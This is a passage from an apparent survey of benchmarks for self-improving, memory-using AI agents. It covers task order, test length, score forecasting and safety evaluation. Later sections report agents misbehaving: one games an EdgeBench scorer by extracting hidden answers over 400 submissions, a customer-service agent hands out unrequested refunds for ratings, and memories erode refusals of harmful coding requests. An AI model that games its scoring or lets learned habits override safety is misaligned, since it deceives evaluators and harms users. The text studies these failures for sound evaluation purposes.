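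The agent may also benefit from a longer or differently worded prompt while making little use of what the notes say. The AhaBench rules therefore require any method that extracts short lessons to compare each lesson with irrelevant text and shuffled text of the same length. Qin and colleagues also tested matched and shuffled memories in Continual AutoResearch.

Huang and Ma froze an agent's memory partway through a stream of tasks, split it into separate claims, and ran later tasks with and without each claim, five times. They counted a claim as harmful only if the score with it was reliably lower. By this measure, about 12–13% of the claims stored by Mem0 were harmful, as were 26–33% of those stored by Trace2Skill, which turns records of past work into skills. A memory can therefore improve an agent's overall score while containing many harmful claims, and deleting them might improve it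 further. The method can miss a mistake that appears in two claims, because removing either one changes nothing and both look harmless.

The survey arranges test designs by how much they can establish:

- A **snapshot** tests the agent once, with whatever memory it has at the end.
- A **stream** scores each task as it comes, although the tasks keep changing and some are harder than others.
- **Repeated probes** measure the same ability at several points, so a change in the score is easier to attribute to a change in the agent.
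- An **interventional panel** adds matched stateful and stateless runs to the probes and keeps a log of everything that might affect them, including what the agent stored, what feedback it got, and when tools or rules changed.

To build a panel, researchers choose the abilities they care about and measure them before the agent has any relevant experience. They measure them again right after the agent has learned, and then after set delays and amounts of unrelated work. The runs before and after learning must use the same model, tools, context length and computing power. The results form a grid, with a row for each point in the stream and a column for each ability. Reading down a column shows when the agent gained an ability and whether it kept it. The panel also needs related tasks that the agent has never seen, to test whether the learning transfers.

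An experiment in the same survey shows why one measurement isn't enough. A Qwen3-30B agent with Mem0 answered the same 50 questions after 64, 128 and 256 training conversations. Compared with an agent whose memory had been reset, it scored 7.1 percentage points higher after 64 conversations, 10.4 points lower after 128 and 13.9 points lower after 256. A single test could have suggested either that memory helped or that it did serious harm, depending on when it was run. When the researchers pooled two sets of runs, the early gain shrank to 3.2 points, but the later losses remained.

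The same experiment had a small flaw that other testers could easily repeat. Mem0 kept storing memories while it answered the 50 questions, so the probe itself gave it some experience, and the two agents' scores differed slightly before any training. Evaluators can avoid this by running each probe on a copy of the agent, as with Voyager's library.

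## How much does the order of tasks change the result?

*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents the same 50 tasks from LifelongAgentBench in two different orders. An agent called Clin had the highest average score in one order and the lowest in the other. The other three agents ranked the same relative to one another both times. The researchers ran each order three times but reported only the rankings, so the scores may have been close.

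Order matters because an agent's early notes affect how it does later tasks, and therefore what it writes down next. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that used a map website to find travel times. When the site failed to load a route, the agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path between two points on a sphere. Some of these estimates earned full marks, so the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier it saved the lesson, the more often it used the method afterwards.

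Task order also matters when learning changes a model's weights. *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022) found that reordering the tasks could substantially increase or reduce how much a model forgot.

### Estimating whether one task helps another

Shuffling tasks can show that order matters, but not what makes one order better than another. Yang and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each task on every other task. They used 120 programming tasks and 120 tasks that require several rounds of tool use, and left out tasks that strong models could already do easily.

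To measure the effect of task *i* on task *j*, they showed a model task *i* as a worked example and then asked it to do task *j*. If *S*(*j*) is the model's score without the example and *S*(*j* | *i*) is its score with it, the effect is

*M*(*i*, *j*) = *S*(*j* | *i*) − *S*(*j*).

If a model solves task *j* 40% of the time alone and 60% of the time after seeing task *i*, the effect of *i* on *j* is +20 points. Unlike a count of shared skills, this effect can be negative, and *i* may help *j* even if *j* doesn't help *i*.

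Three models each tried every pair five times, then voted on whether the first task helped, hurt or had no effect on the second. A pair got a label if at least two models agreed. This happened for 86% of the programming pairs, which is not much higher than the 78% expected from random voting. The published agreement rates also imply that all three models agreed on only about 29% of the labelled programming pairs, so many individual labels are probably wrong.

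The labels are more reliable for groups of tasks than for single tasks. When Yang and colleagues put three to twelve tasks labeled helpful in the prompt, the score on the target task rose by 9 to 14 points. The same number of tasks labeled harmful lowered it by 10 to 16 points, and random tasks raised it by no more than 4. They ran this check only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the three models used to vote on the labels.

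### Measuring transfer and forgetting with a probe

The researchers built each test sequence around a single probe task, which the agent repeats without storing anything from its attempts. Each sequence has four steps:

1. The agent attempts the probe with no accumulated state.
2. It does five tasks that help with the probe, as a warm-up.
3. It attempts the probe again.
4. It does 100 more tasks, with another attempt at the probe after every 6 to 12 of them.

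Each history has 100 tasks. In a helpful history, 70% of them help the agent with the probe, and in a harmful one, 70% hurt its performance. The rest are a random sample of the remaining tasks. Because the two histories contain different tasks, comparing them measures the combined effect of which tasks the agent did and their order. Only the 50-task pilot kept the tasks the same.

Let *c* be the probe score before any experience, *w* the score after the warm-up, and *p* the score on a later attempt. Then, averaging over all the later attempts,

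forward transfer = average of (*p* − *c*)

backward transfer = average of max(0, *p* − *w*)

forgetting = average of max(0, *w* − *p*).

Suppose an agent scores 40 at the start, 60 after the warm-up, and then 70, 50, 30 and 50. The last four scores average 50, so forward transfer is 10. Only the 70 is above 60, so backward transfer is 10/4 = 2.5. The other three scores are below 60 by 10, 30 and 10, so forgetting is 50/4 = 12.5. On average, the agent still does better than at the start, but it has lost half of the 20 points it gained in the warm-up.

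Random variation adds to both backward transfer and forgetting because neither can be negative. An agent that always has a 70% chance of passing a pass-or-fail probe will pass after the warm-up and fail on a given later attempt 21% of the time, and do the reverse equally often. Scored one run at a time, it would show 21 points of forgetting and 21 points of backward transfer without having changed. Subtracting forgetting from backward transfer cancels these added points and leaves the average change since the warm-up.

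### What happened to eight agents

Yang and colleagues tested eight agents on 50 sequences of each kind, with five runs per sequence. The table shows the programming results in percentage points. The gain covers all tasks in the sequence, and the last two columns show the average change in the probe score since the warm-up.

| Agent | Gain, helpful history | Gain, harmful history | Probe, helpful history | Probe, harmful history |
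|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSkill | +3.8 | +3.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| MemRL | +0.8 | +1.2 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| SkillClaw | +0.6 | +1.8 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +5.0 | −10.2 |
| BGE-M3 RAG | −0.2 | −0.3 | −5.3 | −14.9 |
| SimpleMem | −1.2 | −1.2 | +1.8 | −5.8 |
| Clin | −1.3 | −0.6 | −2.4 | −9.8 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | −4.6 | −5.7 | −2.7 | −7.2 |

The kind of history changed the overall gain by at most 1.2 points, even though the probe score fell by as much as 15 points. The overall gain changed little because a task that hurts the probe may be harmless or even useful for other tasks. An assessor who looked only at average scores would miss this drop, and could just as easily miss a large improvement in a dangerous ability.

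Probe scores often declined even when most of the history was helpful. By the twelfth attempt, five of the eight agents scored lower than they had after the warm-up, and only HippoRAG-v2 and SimpleMem scored clearly higher. This may be partly because the warm-up contained only helpful tasks, while almost a third of the later tasks were neutral or harmful. With harmful histories, all eight agents scored lower by the twelfth attempt, with declines ranging from 0.8 points for AutoSkill to 14.3 for BGE-M3 RAG. AutoSkill selects what to use, whereas BGE-M3 RAG pastes the most similar past records into the prompt without checking whether they are useful.

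The table probably exaggerates the difference between the harmful and helpful histories, because agents that gained more from the warm-up also had more to lose. Six of the eight agents had higher forward transfer in the harmful histories, which seems backwards. The published figures imply that the warm-up raised BGE-M3 RAG's probe score by 20 points in the harmful histories but only 6 in the helpful ones. Both kinds of history had the same kind of warm-up, so the probes presumably differed.

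The tool-use results were quite different. Clin had the largest gain, about 3.5 points with either history, while AutoSkill did slightly worse than an agent without memory. Average probe scores stayed within about five points of the score after the warm-up, and three agents generally scored no worse after a harmful history than after a helpful one. All eight agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger model would be less sensitive to its history.

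### Recent experience counts for more

Yang and colleagues used shorter programming sequences to study the effect of switching between helpful and harmful tasks. The agent attempted the probe at the start, after five tasks, and after five more. Each set of five was either all helpful or all harmful, and the researchers used the same probes for all four combinations.

Five helpful tasks at the start improved all eight agents. Five harmful ones lowered the scores of four agents, by up to 14.7 points, but the other four still improved. Seven of the eight agents recovered when helpful tasks followed harmful ones, and five lost some of their gains when the order was reversed.

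An agent's score on the probe therefore depended more on its last few tasks than on its whole history. If the agent has just been doing unhelpful work, a low score is weak evidence for an inability argument, because five well-chosen tasks may raise it. An evaluator who wants to measure an agent's best performance should give it the most useful tasks shortly before the test.

### One kind of work or several

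Some agents do the same kind of work all month, while others switch between several kinds in a day. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared these patterns using 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks. The tasks included operating apps, calling software functions, web research, expert-level exam questions, fixing bugs and customer support for a telecoms company.

In the isolated streams, the agent started each benchmark with no accumulated state. In the sequential stream, it worked through the benchmarks in a fixed order and kept its state throughout. In the interleaved stream, the researchers shuffled all 300 tasks together. They tested five learning methods on three models and used three random orders of the tasks. The agents never saw the correct answers, so they had to judge their work from the results of their actions.

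These are the average gains over the five methods, in percentage points:

| Model | Score without memory | Isolated | Sequential | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.8% | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9% | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 |
| All three | | +1.37 | +0.75 | +0.90 |

Isolated streams gave the largest gains, but the three kinds of stream differed by less than the variation Yan and colleagues report for isolated streams alone. The choice of model mattered more. Yan and colleagues conclude that a weak model fails to benefit from its experience because too much of that experience consists of failures. That conclusion is too strong for GPT-5.4, which did learn from experience on Continual Learning Bench, where the tasks shared a hidden structure and the feedback was informative.

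The effect of order also depends on the learning method, which the average doesn't show. ACE, which adds its lessons directly to the prompt, gained 2.28 points in isolated streams and lost 1.26 in interleaved ones. ReasoningBank, which retrieves only the lessons that seem relevant to the current task, gained more in interleaved streams (1.79 points) than in isolated ones (0.78). A test on mixed tasks could therefore underestimate how much an agent using ACE would learn from a customer who gives it only one kind of work.

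### Order or luck?

On some benchmarks, scores varied enormously between the three random orders. These are some of the most variable results, with one stable result for comparison:

| Model and method | Tasks | Without memory | With memory, in three orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, A-Mem | Telecoms support, isolated | 50% | 12%, 54%, 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, A-Mem | Function calls, isolated | 58% | 62%, 26%, 74% |
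| Claude Opus 4.7, Harness | Telecoms support, sequential | 80% | 94%, 42%, 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, AutoSkill | Function calls, isolated | 86% | 86%, 86%, 86% |

Harness is a method that rewrites the agent's instructions, skills and memories together. GPT-5.4 with A-Mem averaged exactly 50% on the telecoms tasks, the same as without memory. Someone who saw only the average would think memory made no difference.

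If the 50 telecoms tasks were independent, chance would typically move a score of 50% by about 7 points, which can't explain a range from 12% to 84%. But the tasks aren't independent when an agent has a memory, because one bad early note can make it fail many later tasks. Yan and colleagues ran each order only once, so it's unclear whether the agent would write the same bad note in a repeat run.

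Their own results allow a rough check of how much scores vary by chance. The app tasks come first in the sequential stream, so the agent does them in the same order as in the isolated stream and with the same empty memory. Even so, the same model and method's scores on these tasks differed by up to about seven points between the two streams. Scores on the telecoms tasks may vary more than that, but some of their spread must come from chance.

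Ye and colleagues separated order from chance by running each order three times. They used two sets of web-browsing tasks, WebArena and VisualWebArena, with GPT-5-mini as the model. Researchers usually run these tasks in numerical order, which starts with easier tasks, probably because the people who wrote them began with simple ones. Ye and colleagues compared that default order with two random ones:

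| Tasks and method | Without memory | Default order | First random order | Second random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank appeared to help slightly in the default task order but clearly hurt performance in the random ones. The apparent benefit could be chance, and three extra runs didn't settle the matter. The drop in the random orders is larger and appeared with both methods. Shuffling also lowered ReasoningBank's WebArena scores by three to four points with two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shuffling did not hurt ReasoningBank on VisualWebArena.

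The agent did worse partly because it wrote down lessons it could not use, such as advice to call a website's programming interface when it could only click and type in a browser. When Ye and colleagues gave the model that writes the lessons more information about the tasks and the environment, ReasoningBank recovered 31% of what it had lost relative to the agent without memory. The rest of the loss remains unexplained.

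Changing the order can also change which method looks best. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, had agents learn from five simulated trading sessions and then tested them on new ones. In the original order, a method called SkillOpt beat an agent that learned nothing by 5.6 points. In reverse order, it finished 3.9 points behind. SkillBoost went from 0.2 points behind to 5.9 ahead, and a third method did best in another order. The experiment was small, but it suggests that no single order gives every agent its best result.

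### Which orders should a safety test use?

An average over random orders is a reasonable estimate of an agent's performance in typical use if its jobs arrive in no particular order. Real work is often less random, since similar jobs tend to come together or return at intervals. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) covers both cases, with streams where related tasks come one after another and streams where they return after several other tasks.

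A claim about how high an agent can score depends instead on the most favourable order that could plausibly occur. Suppose a developer argues that an agent is safe because it will score below 80% on some dangerous kind of task. If the agent had the same scores as GPT-5.4 with A-Mem, its average of 50% would seem well below that limit, but it would have reached 84% in one of only three orders. SkillBoost's average gain over three orders was 2.1 points, about a third of its gain in the best order.

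A user could deliberately create a favourable order, for instance by starting with easy tasks. One could also arise by accident when many copies of an agent are in use. If one order in a thousand takes an agent over a dangerous threshold, and 10,000 customers each run a copy, about ten copies would cross it.

An assessor can't try every order to find the best one. Ten tasks can be arranged in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways, and at an hour per run, testing them all one after another would take about 414 years. The 50 tasks in Yang and colleagues' pilot have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders. Even *EASE* (2026), which was designed to test the effect of order, tried only six orders of 120 tasks.

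An assessor could use the PATH-Bench method to search for favourable orders without trying them all. A set of 120 tasks has 14,280 pairs to label, but each label needs only short trials with one worked example instead of a full learning run. The assessor could choose a probe that represents the dangerous ability, build several histories from tasks that help with it, and put the most helpful tasks last. Running the same tasks in random orders would then show how much the order contributed. Since the best of several runs is partly luck, the assessor should also repeat the most successful order.

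This kind of search can find a high score but can't prove that it is the highest possible. Labels for pairs of tasks miss cases where two tasks help only in combination, and they can miss chains. The wholesaler's date function, for example, helps with the late fees mainly through the list of late invoices, so a test of the function and the fees alone might find no effect. The labels also leave out how far apart the tasks are. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) reports that distance changes how similar tasks affect each other, at least in neural networks that learn by changing their weights.

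Developers may also be able to make a released agent less sensitive to a bad task order. Yang and colleagues added a step before each task in which the model decides whether to use, summarise or ignore the retrieved experience. In harmful programming histories, this cut HippoRAG-v2's forgetting by 16.8 points and raised its forward transfer by 3.3. But it lowered AutoSkill's average programming score by two to three points, perhaps because AutoSkill already selected experience well.

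## How long must a test run?

An agent that fails a test might have succeeded if the test had run longer. The amount of experience a test allows, called its horizon, can determine whether an agent seems to learn at all, but designers often set it to fit their budget.

### Four kinds of length

A benchmark can be long because it has many tasks, like the 500 database tasks in LifelongAgentBench. It can give the agent a long history to read, like the 1.5 million tokens in the larger version of LongMemEval. It can keep the agent working on one task for many hours. Or it can simulate a long period of calendar time, as *CEO-Bench* (2026) does by having an agent run a company for 500 simulated days.

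A benchmark that is long in one of these senses is often short in another. An agent can finish a database task with a few queries, so 500 such tasks reveal little about what it could do with a whole day for one problem. A system that reads 1.5 million tokens of chat only has to answer a question about them. Simulated time can also pass quickly. AhaBench's vending-machine business runs for a simulated year, but the agent can look back over only a few recent steps. A shorter simulation can still be hard. When CEO-Bench cut its simulation to 50 days, none of the models tested ended with more cash than it started with.

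Some evaluators instead measure a task by how long it would take a skilled person. That describes the task's difficulty, not how much experience the agent gets. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, points out that a benchmark made of independent tasks can't show whether doing one task made an agent better at the next, however long each task is.

### Twelve hours on one task

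Doubao's *EdgeBench* (2026), published in July by the Chinese company ByteDance, draws on about 38,000 hours of agents working on 134 tasks. The tasks include writing large computer-checked proofs, forecasting solar power and playing the dungeon game NetHack. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours, during which it can submit an attempt, get feedback from a separate judging program, and revise its work. Its score is its best result so far, so the score never falls.

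Averaged over the tasks, scores closely followed a log-sigmoid curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^*β*).

Here *S*(*t*) is the average score after *t* hours, *S*max is the ceiling the curve approaches, *t*mid is the time when the score reaches half the ceiling, and *β* sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale. Past the midpoint, each doubling of time adds less to the score than the one before.

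Doubao explains this shape by treating a task as a network of small gains, such as a fact learned or a test passed, each of which makes its neighbours easier to reach. If *x* is the share of the ceiling reached so far, progress depends both on the gains the agent can build on (*x*) and on those still to be made (1 − *x*):

d*x*/d(ln *t*) = *βx*(1 − *x*).

The equation uses the logarithm of time because each step up in difficulty is assumed to multiply the searching the agent must do. Solving it gives the curve above.

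The curve fits very closely, with an average *R*² of 0.998, meaning it accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the average score over time. But an average of hundreds of rising curves is bound to be smooth, and the researchers found that several other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. They preferred this one because of the theory, although curves that are similar for 12 hours can still diverge later.

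A best-so-far score also rises through luck alone, since more attempts give more chances of a good one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) objects that EdgeBench's curve shows how scores improve but gives no reference for judging when an agent has levelled off, and proposes independent attempts as that reference. EdgeBench includes one such comparison, on 17 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points out of 100 in a continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts averaged 36.1. Keeping its work and feedback therefore helped the agent more than extra attempts alone did.

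### Forecasting hour 12 from hour 8

The curve has three unknowns, so three scores are enough to fit it. Over the whole benchmark, Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight. The formula implies that each time *t* doubles, the change in 1/*S*(*t*) shrinks by a constant factor, 2^(−*β*). The two changes here are 0.00376 and 0.00180. Their ratio is 0.479, so *β* is about 1.06. Adding up all the later changes gives a ceiling of about 54.3, which puts the midpoint at 0.83 hours. The forecast for hour 12 is then

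*S*(12) = 54.3 / (1 + (0.83/12)^1.06) ≈ 51.3.

The agent's actual average was 51.3. The same calculation for all five models gives:

| Model | Forecast for hour 12 | Actual score | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.2 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.1 | 39.3 | 55.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.5 | 37.4 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.1 | 31.0 | 34.7 |

The forecasts are good, but they cover only four more hours. The largest error, for GPT-5.4, may be due to service interruptions, which became more common after hour six.

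The ceilings, which an inability argument would need, are much less believable. GLM-5.1 finished 14 points behind Opus 4.8 but has the highest ceiling, because its score was levelling off more slowly. The ceilings are also sensitive to which scores go into the fit. Using Opus 4.8's scores from hours two, four and six lowers its ceiling to 52.3 and its forecast for hour 12 to 50.4. EdgeBench's researchers warn that the fitted ceiling may not be an absolute limit.

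Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, tested forecasts for individual categories of tasks from EdgeBench and a similar benchmark, AutoLab. (This is a different Zheng from the one behind LifelongAgentBench.) They fitted curves to the earlier part of each run and predicted the rest. Fitting a separate curve for each model gave a typical error of 2.5 points, only a little better than the 3.1 points from assuming that the agent would make no further progress. Their own method, which also used the models' scores on 29 other benchmarks, reduced the error to 2.3 points.

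### What the average hides

Progress on a single task is much more uneven. Doubao shows that some agents improve gradually, some level off early, and some stay flat until a late breakthrough. In one run, GPT-5.5 spent 12 hours reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal from detector data, and its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised the score by at least 0.1 points. The score was about 52 after four hours and jumped to nearly 60 within the next hour, when the model worked out which part of the analysis was lowering its score the most.

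If a hundred tasks each have one breakthrough at a different time, their average score will rise smoothly and won't predict when any one breakthrough will happen. The reanalysis by Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern. Between the first and last intervals they measured, average scores rose from 38 to 45, but the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% to 48%. Early scores poorly predicted which models would improve. For example, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started with similar scores in formal mathematics, but their scores later diverged.

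They also devised a rule for stopping runs that no longer seem worth continuing. It saved about a third of the running time and lowered scores by 2.4% on AutoLab and 3.3% on EdgeBench. That is a good trade for a company paying for computing time. A safety assessor should be more cautious, because even if the average loss is small, the rule could stop the one run that was about to succeed.

A dangerous task may fit the average curve even less well. EdgeBench's tasks offer partial credit and detailed feedback, whereas an agent attempting a cyberattack might learn only that it failed. The theory behind the curve also assumes no strong bottlenecks, and an attack could depend entirely on finding one flaw. An assessor can use the curve to help decide how much longer to test, but not to claim that an agent stuck at zero after eight hours will still be at zero after 12.

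Long runs with feedback also give an agent more time to game the scoring. In an early version of an EdgeBench task on fluid flow, an agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers, then submitted a table of them and scored a perfect 1. The best attempt that modelled the physics scored 0.165. The researchers changed or removed the tasks where they found such tricks, but someone still needs to check how an agent achieved a sudden late rise in its score.

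### A head start that fades

An EdgeBench agent has many hours for its task but brings nothing from earlier ones. Continual AutoResearch, published in November 2026, tests whether agents benefit from earlier work on short tasks. It uses streams of 30-minute machine-learning projects, such as classifying data, forecasting electricity use and finding an equation that fits a set of measurements. Qin and colleagues ran five agents on nine streams, both with experience carried over between projects (stateful) and without it (stateless). They excluded the first project in each stream, when neither version has any experience, which left 32 projects per agent. They scored every submission on hidden data after the run, so the agents could not adjust their work to those scores.

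The table shows how far the stateful agent's best solution was ahead at four points in the time limit, on a 100-point scale:

| Agent | 25% | 50% | 75% | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +44.6 | +26.1 | +13.2 | +1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +26.7 | +21.3 | +24.6 | +6.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +18.3 | +19.8 | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +18.9 | +1.6 | −6.2 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +11.4 | +9.5 | +3.5 | −1.2 |
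| Average | +24.0 | +15.7 | +6.5 | +1.2 |

The early lead is so large partly because an agent scores zero until it submits a working solution, and a quarter of the time limit is seven and a half minutes. Kimi K3 took an average of 9.5 minutes to submit one in its stateful runs and 18.7 minutes in its stateless runs. Stateless agents eventually averaged between 70 and 81 points, so if only the stateful agent had submitted a working solution by then in a third of the projects, that would produce about the 24-point lead.

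Qin and colleagues separated this head start from the rest of the gain. They first averaged the lead over the whole time limit, then started the clock at each run's first working solution, and finally subtracted the score of that solution as well:

| Agent | Whole time limit | From the first solution | Also subtracting its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +6.6 | −0.2 |
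| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.5 | −3.2 |

Kimi K3's lead came almost entirely from starting sooner, while Sonnet 4.6 also started with better solutions. Experience did not help any agent improve its first solution faster. A high score is harder to get in the last column, though, because an agent that starts with a better solution has less room to improve it.

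The time limit can therefore determine how useful memory appears. If Kimi K3 had worked at the same pace with a 12-minute limit, it would typically have had a solution with its memory and none without it, so memory would have looked decisive. At 30 minutes, memory looked almost useless because the difference was less than two points. Each result would be right for users who have that much time.

An evaluator can't learn how an agent would score with a 12-minute limit by checking its score 12 minutes into a 30-minute run. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) ran an agent with several time limits and found that its scores at the same elapsed time varied considerably, although only the stated limit and the reminders of the time left had changed. The agent seems to adjust how much it explores to the time it expects to have.

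Qin and colleagues ran separate tests with limits of 15, 30 and 60 minutes, using GPT-5.6-Sol on one stream. With more time, the gain in the final score shrank, but the gain in the first solution grew. This may be because the agent had learned more from each longer project before it began the next one.

### Relevant and irrelevant notes

A stateful agent in these tests kept its whole conversation and all its files, so it could reuse old code without having learned any general lesson. To test the lessons alone, the researchers started a new session for each forecasting project in one stream and let only short notes carry over. The agents had written these notes about earlier experiments, including the evidence for each claim and when it might fail. Some sessions got notes from the same stream, some got notes from unrelated streams, and some got none. This is how much better agents did with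 the related notes than with the unrelated ones:

| Agent | First solution | Whole time limit | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2.9 | +25.6 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.9 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.6 | −15.5 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +3.9 | −27.3 | −3.2 |

Related notes gave three of the four agents a better first solution, but they didn't reliably help after that. Sonnet 4.6's final score was 14.7 points higher with related notes than with none, but it was also 14.9 points higher with unrelated notes. Without that second comparison, the first would have looked like strong evidence that the agent had learned something about these projects. The notes may have contained general advice about forecasting, or the runs without notes may have been unlucky.

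In one project, related notes helped Sonnet 4.6 early but hurt its final result. When the notes closely matched its data and recommended a type of model, it had a working version after 9.2 minutes. With unrelated notes, it took 21.4 minutes but tried more approaches and ended with a smaller error (0.543 against 0.588). With no notes, it did slightly better still.

An agent can also learn lessons about the time limit. Opus 5 once missed a deadline because it started a large experiment before saving any solution. It then wrote itself a rule to submit something within about three minutes. On a later project it followed the rule and made only two working submissions, while the stateless agent made eight and finished with a better model. Other programs were competing for the same computer, which may explain some of the difference. A rule learned under a 30-minute deadline could work poorly for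 an agent that has all day.

These results all come from short streams of three to five projects, and most comparisons use a single pair of runs. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times with GPT-5.6-Sol, the average lead over the time limit varied by up to 7.1 points. That is more than the entire lead of GPT-5.6-Sol or GPT-5.4, though they call the variation small. The leads of about 21 points for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are more reliable.

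The effect of longer streams is also unclear. GPT-5.4 attempted one weather-forecasting project after two, four or six earlier ones. Its first solution was always better than a fresh agent's, by 3.6 to 5.5 points. But after six earlier projects, its score averaged across the allotted time was 31 points lower than the fresh agent's. There was only one run of each length, so this could be due to chance.

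### When has an agent stopped improving?

A low score on a short test can mean that the agent can't do the task or that it ran out of time. *AutoDataBench* (2026) checked which was true by repeating a test with a time limit of 180 minutes instead of 45. Its agents write tasks for training another model, and these must be neither too easy nor too hard for that model. In the shorter test, Kimi K3 scored only 0.06 on one of three sets of tasks. In the longer test, its score on that set improved more than its scores on the other two. The agent had to try its drafts on the other model and adjust them to find the right difficulty, which took time.

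A longer test can also change which system looks best. *Avalon-M1* (2026) ran 49 EdgeBench tasks with a single agent and with teams. The single agent led at first because the teams had to hire members and make plans, but teams with two or four hired agents overtook it after about 25 minutes. The teams finished slightly ahead, scoring 0.192 and 0.198 against the single agent's 0.185.

Even when a score has stopped rising, the plateau may reflect the test's set-up rather than the model's limit. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), a test of electronic circuit design, ran one model at several settings for how hard it should think. At the three lower settings, the model solved nothing more after two hours. At the two highest, it gained another 6 and 10 percentage points by hour six. In every failed run at the lowest setting, the model made its last change to the circuit within the first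 hour, so the remaining five hours didn't show what it could do if it kept trying. *AREX-2* (2026) found a similar difference between agents on 188 computer-science problems. Two stopped improving within three hours, while a third was still improving at five.

An assessor also shouldn't assume that a newer model's scores will level off where an older model's did. On 18 EdgeBench tasks where models began with similar scores, the amount the best models improved in two hours roughly doubled every three months between September 2025 and May 2026.

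The assessor of any inability argument should therefore ask for the whole score curve as well as the final score, and for separate runs with different time limits. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. A flat stretch is better evidence of inability, but its weight depends on how long the agent had been working when the stretch began. If progress follows the logarithm of time, two flat hours after hour two cover a full doubling of working time, while two flat hours after hour ten cover only about a quarter of a doubling. An agent that last improved at hour 12 would have to go without progress until hour 24 to cover a full doubling.

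## Would these benchmarks notice an agent becoming less safe?

These benchmarks mostly would not detect an agent becoming less safe, because nearly all of the learning benchmarks score only whether the agent completed its tasks. Suppose a customer-service agent earns a point whenever a customer gives it a high rating. It finds that refunds please people, makes a note of this, and starts offering refunds to customers who never asked for one. A benchmark would record its rising score as learning.

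*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, warns against treating evidence about capability as evidence about safety. A test showing that an agent reuses its memories or skills gives us a reason to check whether the reuse is safe, but doesn't show that it is.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Memory can change an agent's abilities (what it can do when it tries) or its tendencies (what it does in the course of its work). For example, a coding agent that has always been able to delete a company's database might stop asking for permission first. This would make it more dangerous even though its abilities haven't changed. Inability arguments are about abilities, while many other safety claims, such as that an agent refuses harmful requests, are about tendencies.

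Benchmark scores can easily make an agent that has become less safe look like one that has learned. If an agent refuses a dangerous task at the start of a stream and attempts it at the end, its success rate may rise from zero even though it has learned nothing about the task. An assessor therefore needs to count refusals separately from failures.

### Refusals after routine coding work

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through three rounds of real software bugs and write down general strategies. They then asked it for harmful programs, with and without those strategies in its prompt. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests that succeeded from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights never changed, so it was presumably already able to write many of these programs.

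The comparison shows the effect of adding the strategies to the prompt, but not whether their content mattered. Unrelated coding advice of the same length might also have made the agent refuse less often. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, but much of the drop in refusals remained.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in which some action had earned good feedback, then gave each model a new request for which that action would be wrong. In one case, a medical agent had received good feedback for reassuring anxious patients, and it then suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. None of the seven models did anything unsafe without the histories. With them, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved unsafely in more than 60% of cases. Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and a person judged the replies.

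These histories are hand-made and very short, so they show that a misleading memory can cause harm but not that ordinary work would produce one. A longer simulation comes closer to showing that. A customer-service agent dealt with 100 rounds of simulated customers, and every ten rounds the researchers gave it the same kind of ten-request test. It stayed about as safe as before until round 60, when its behaviour suddenly got much worse, so a test at round 50 would have missed the decline. Shortly before the decline, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

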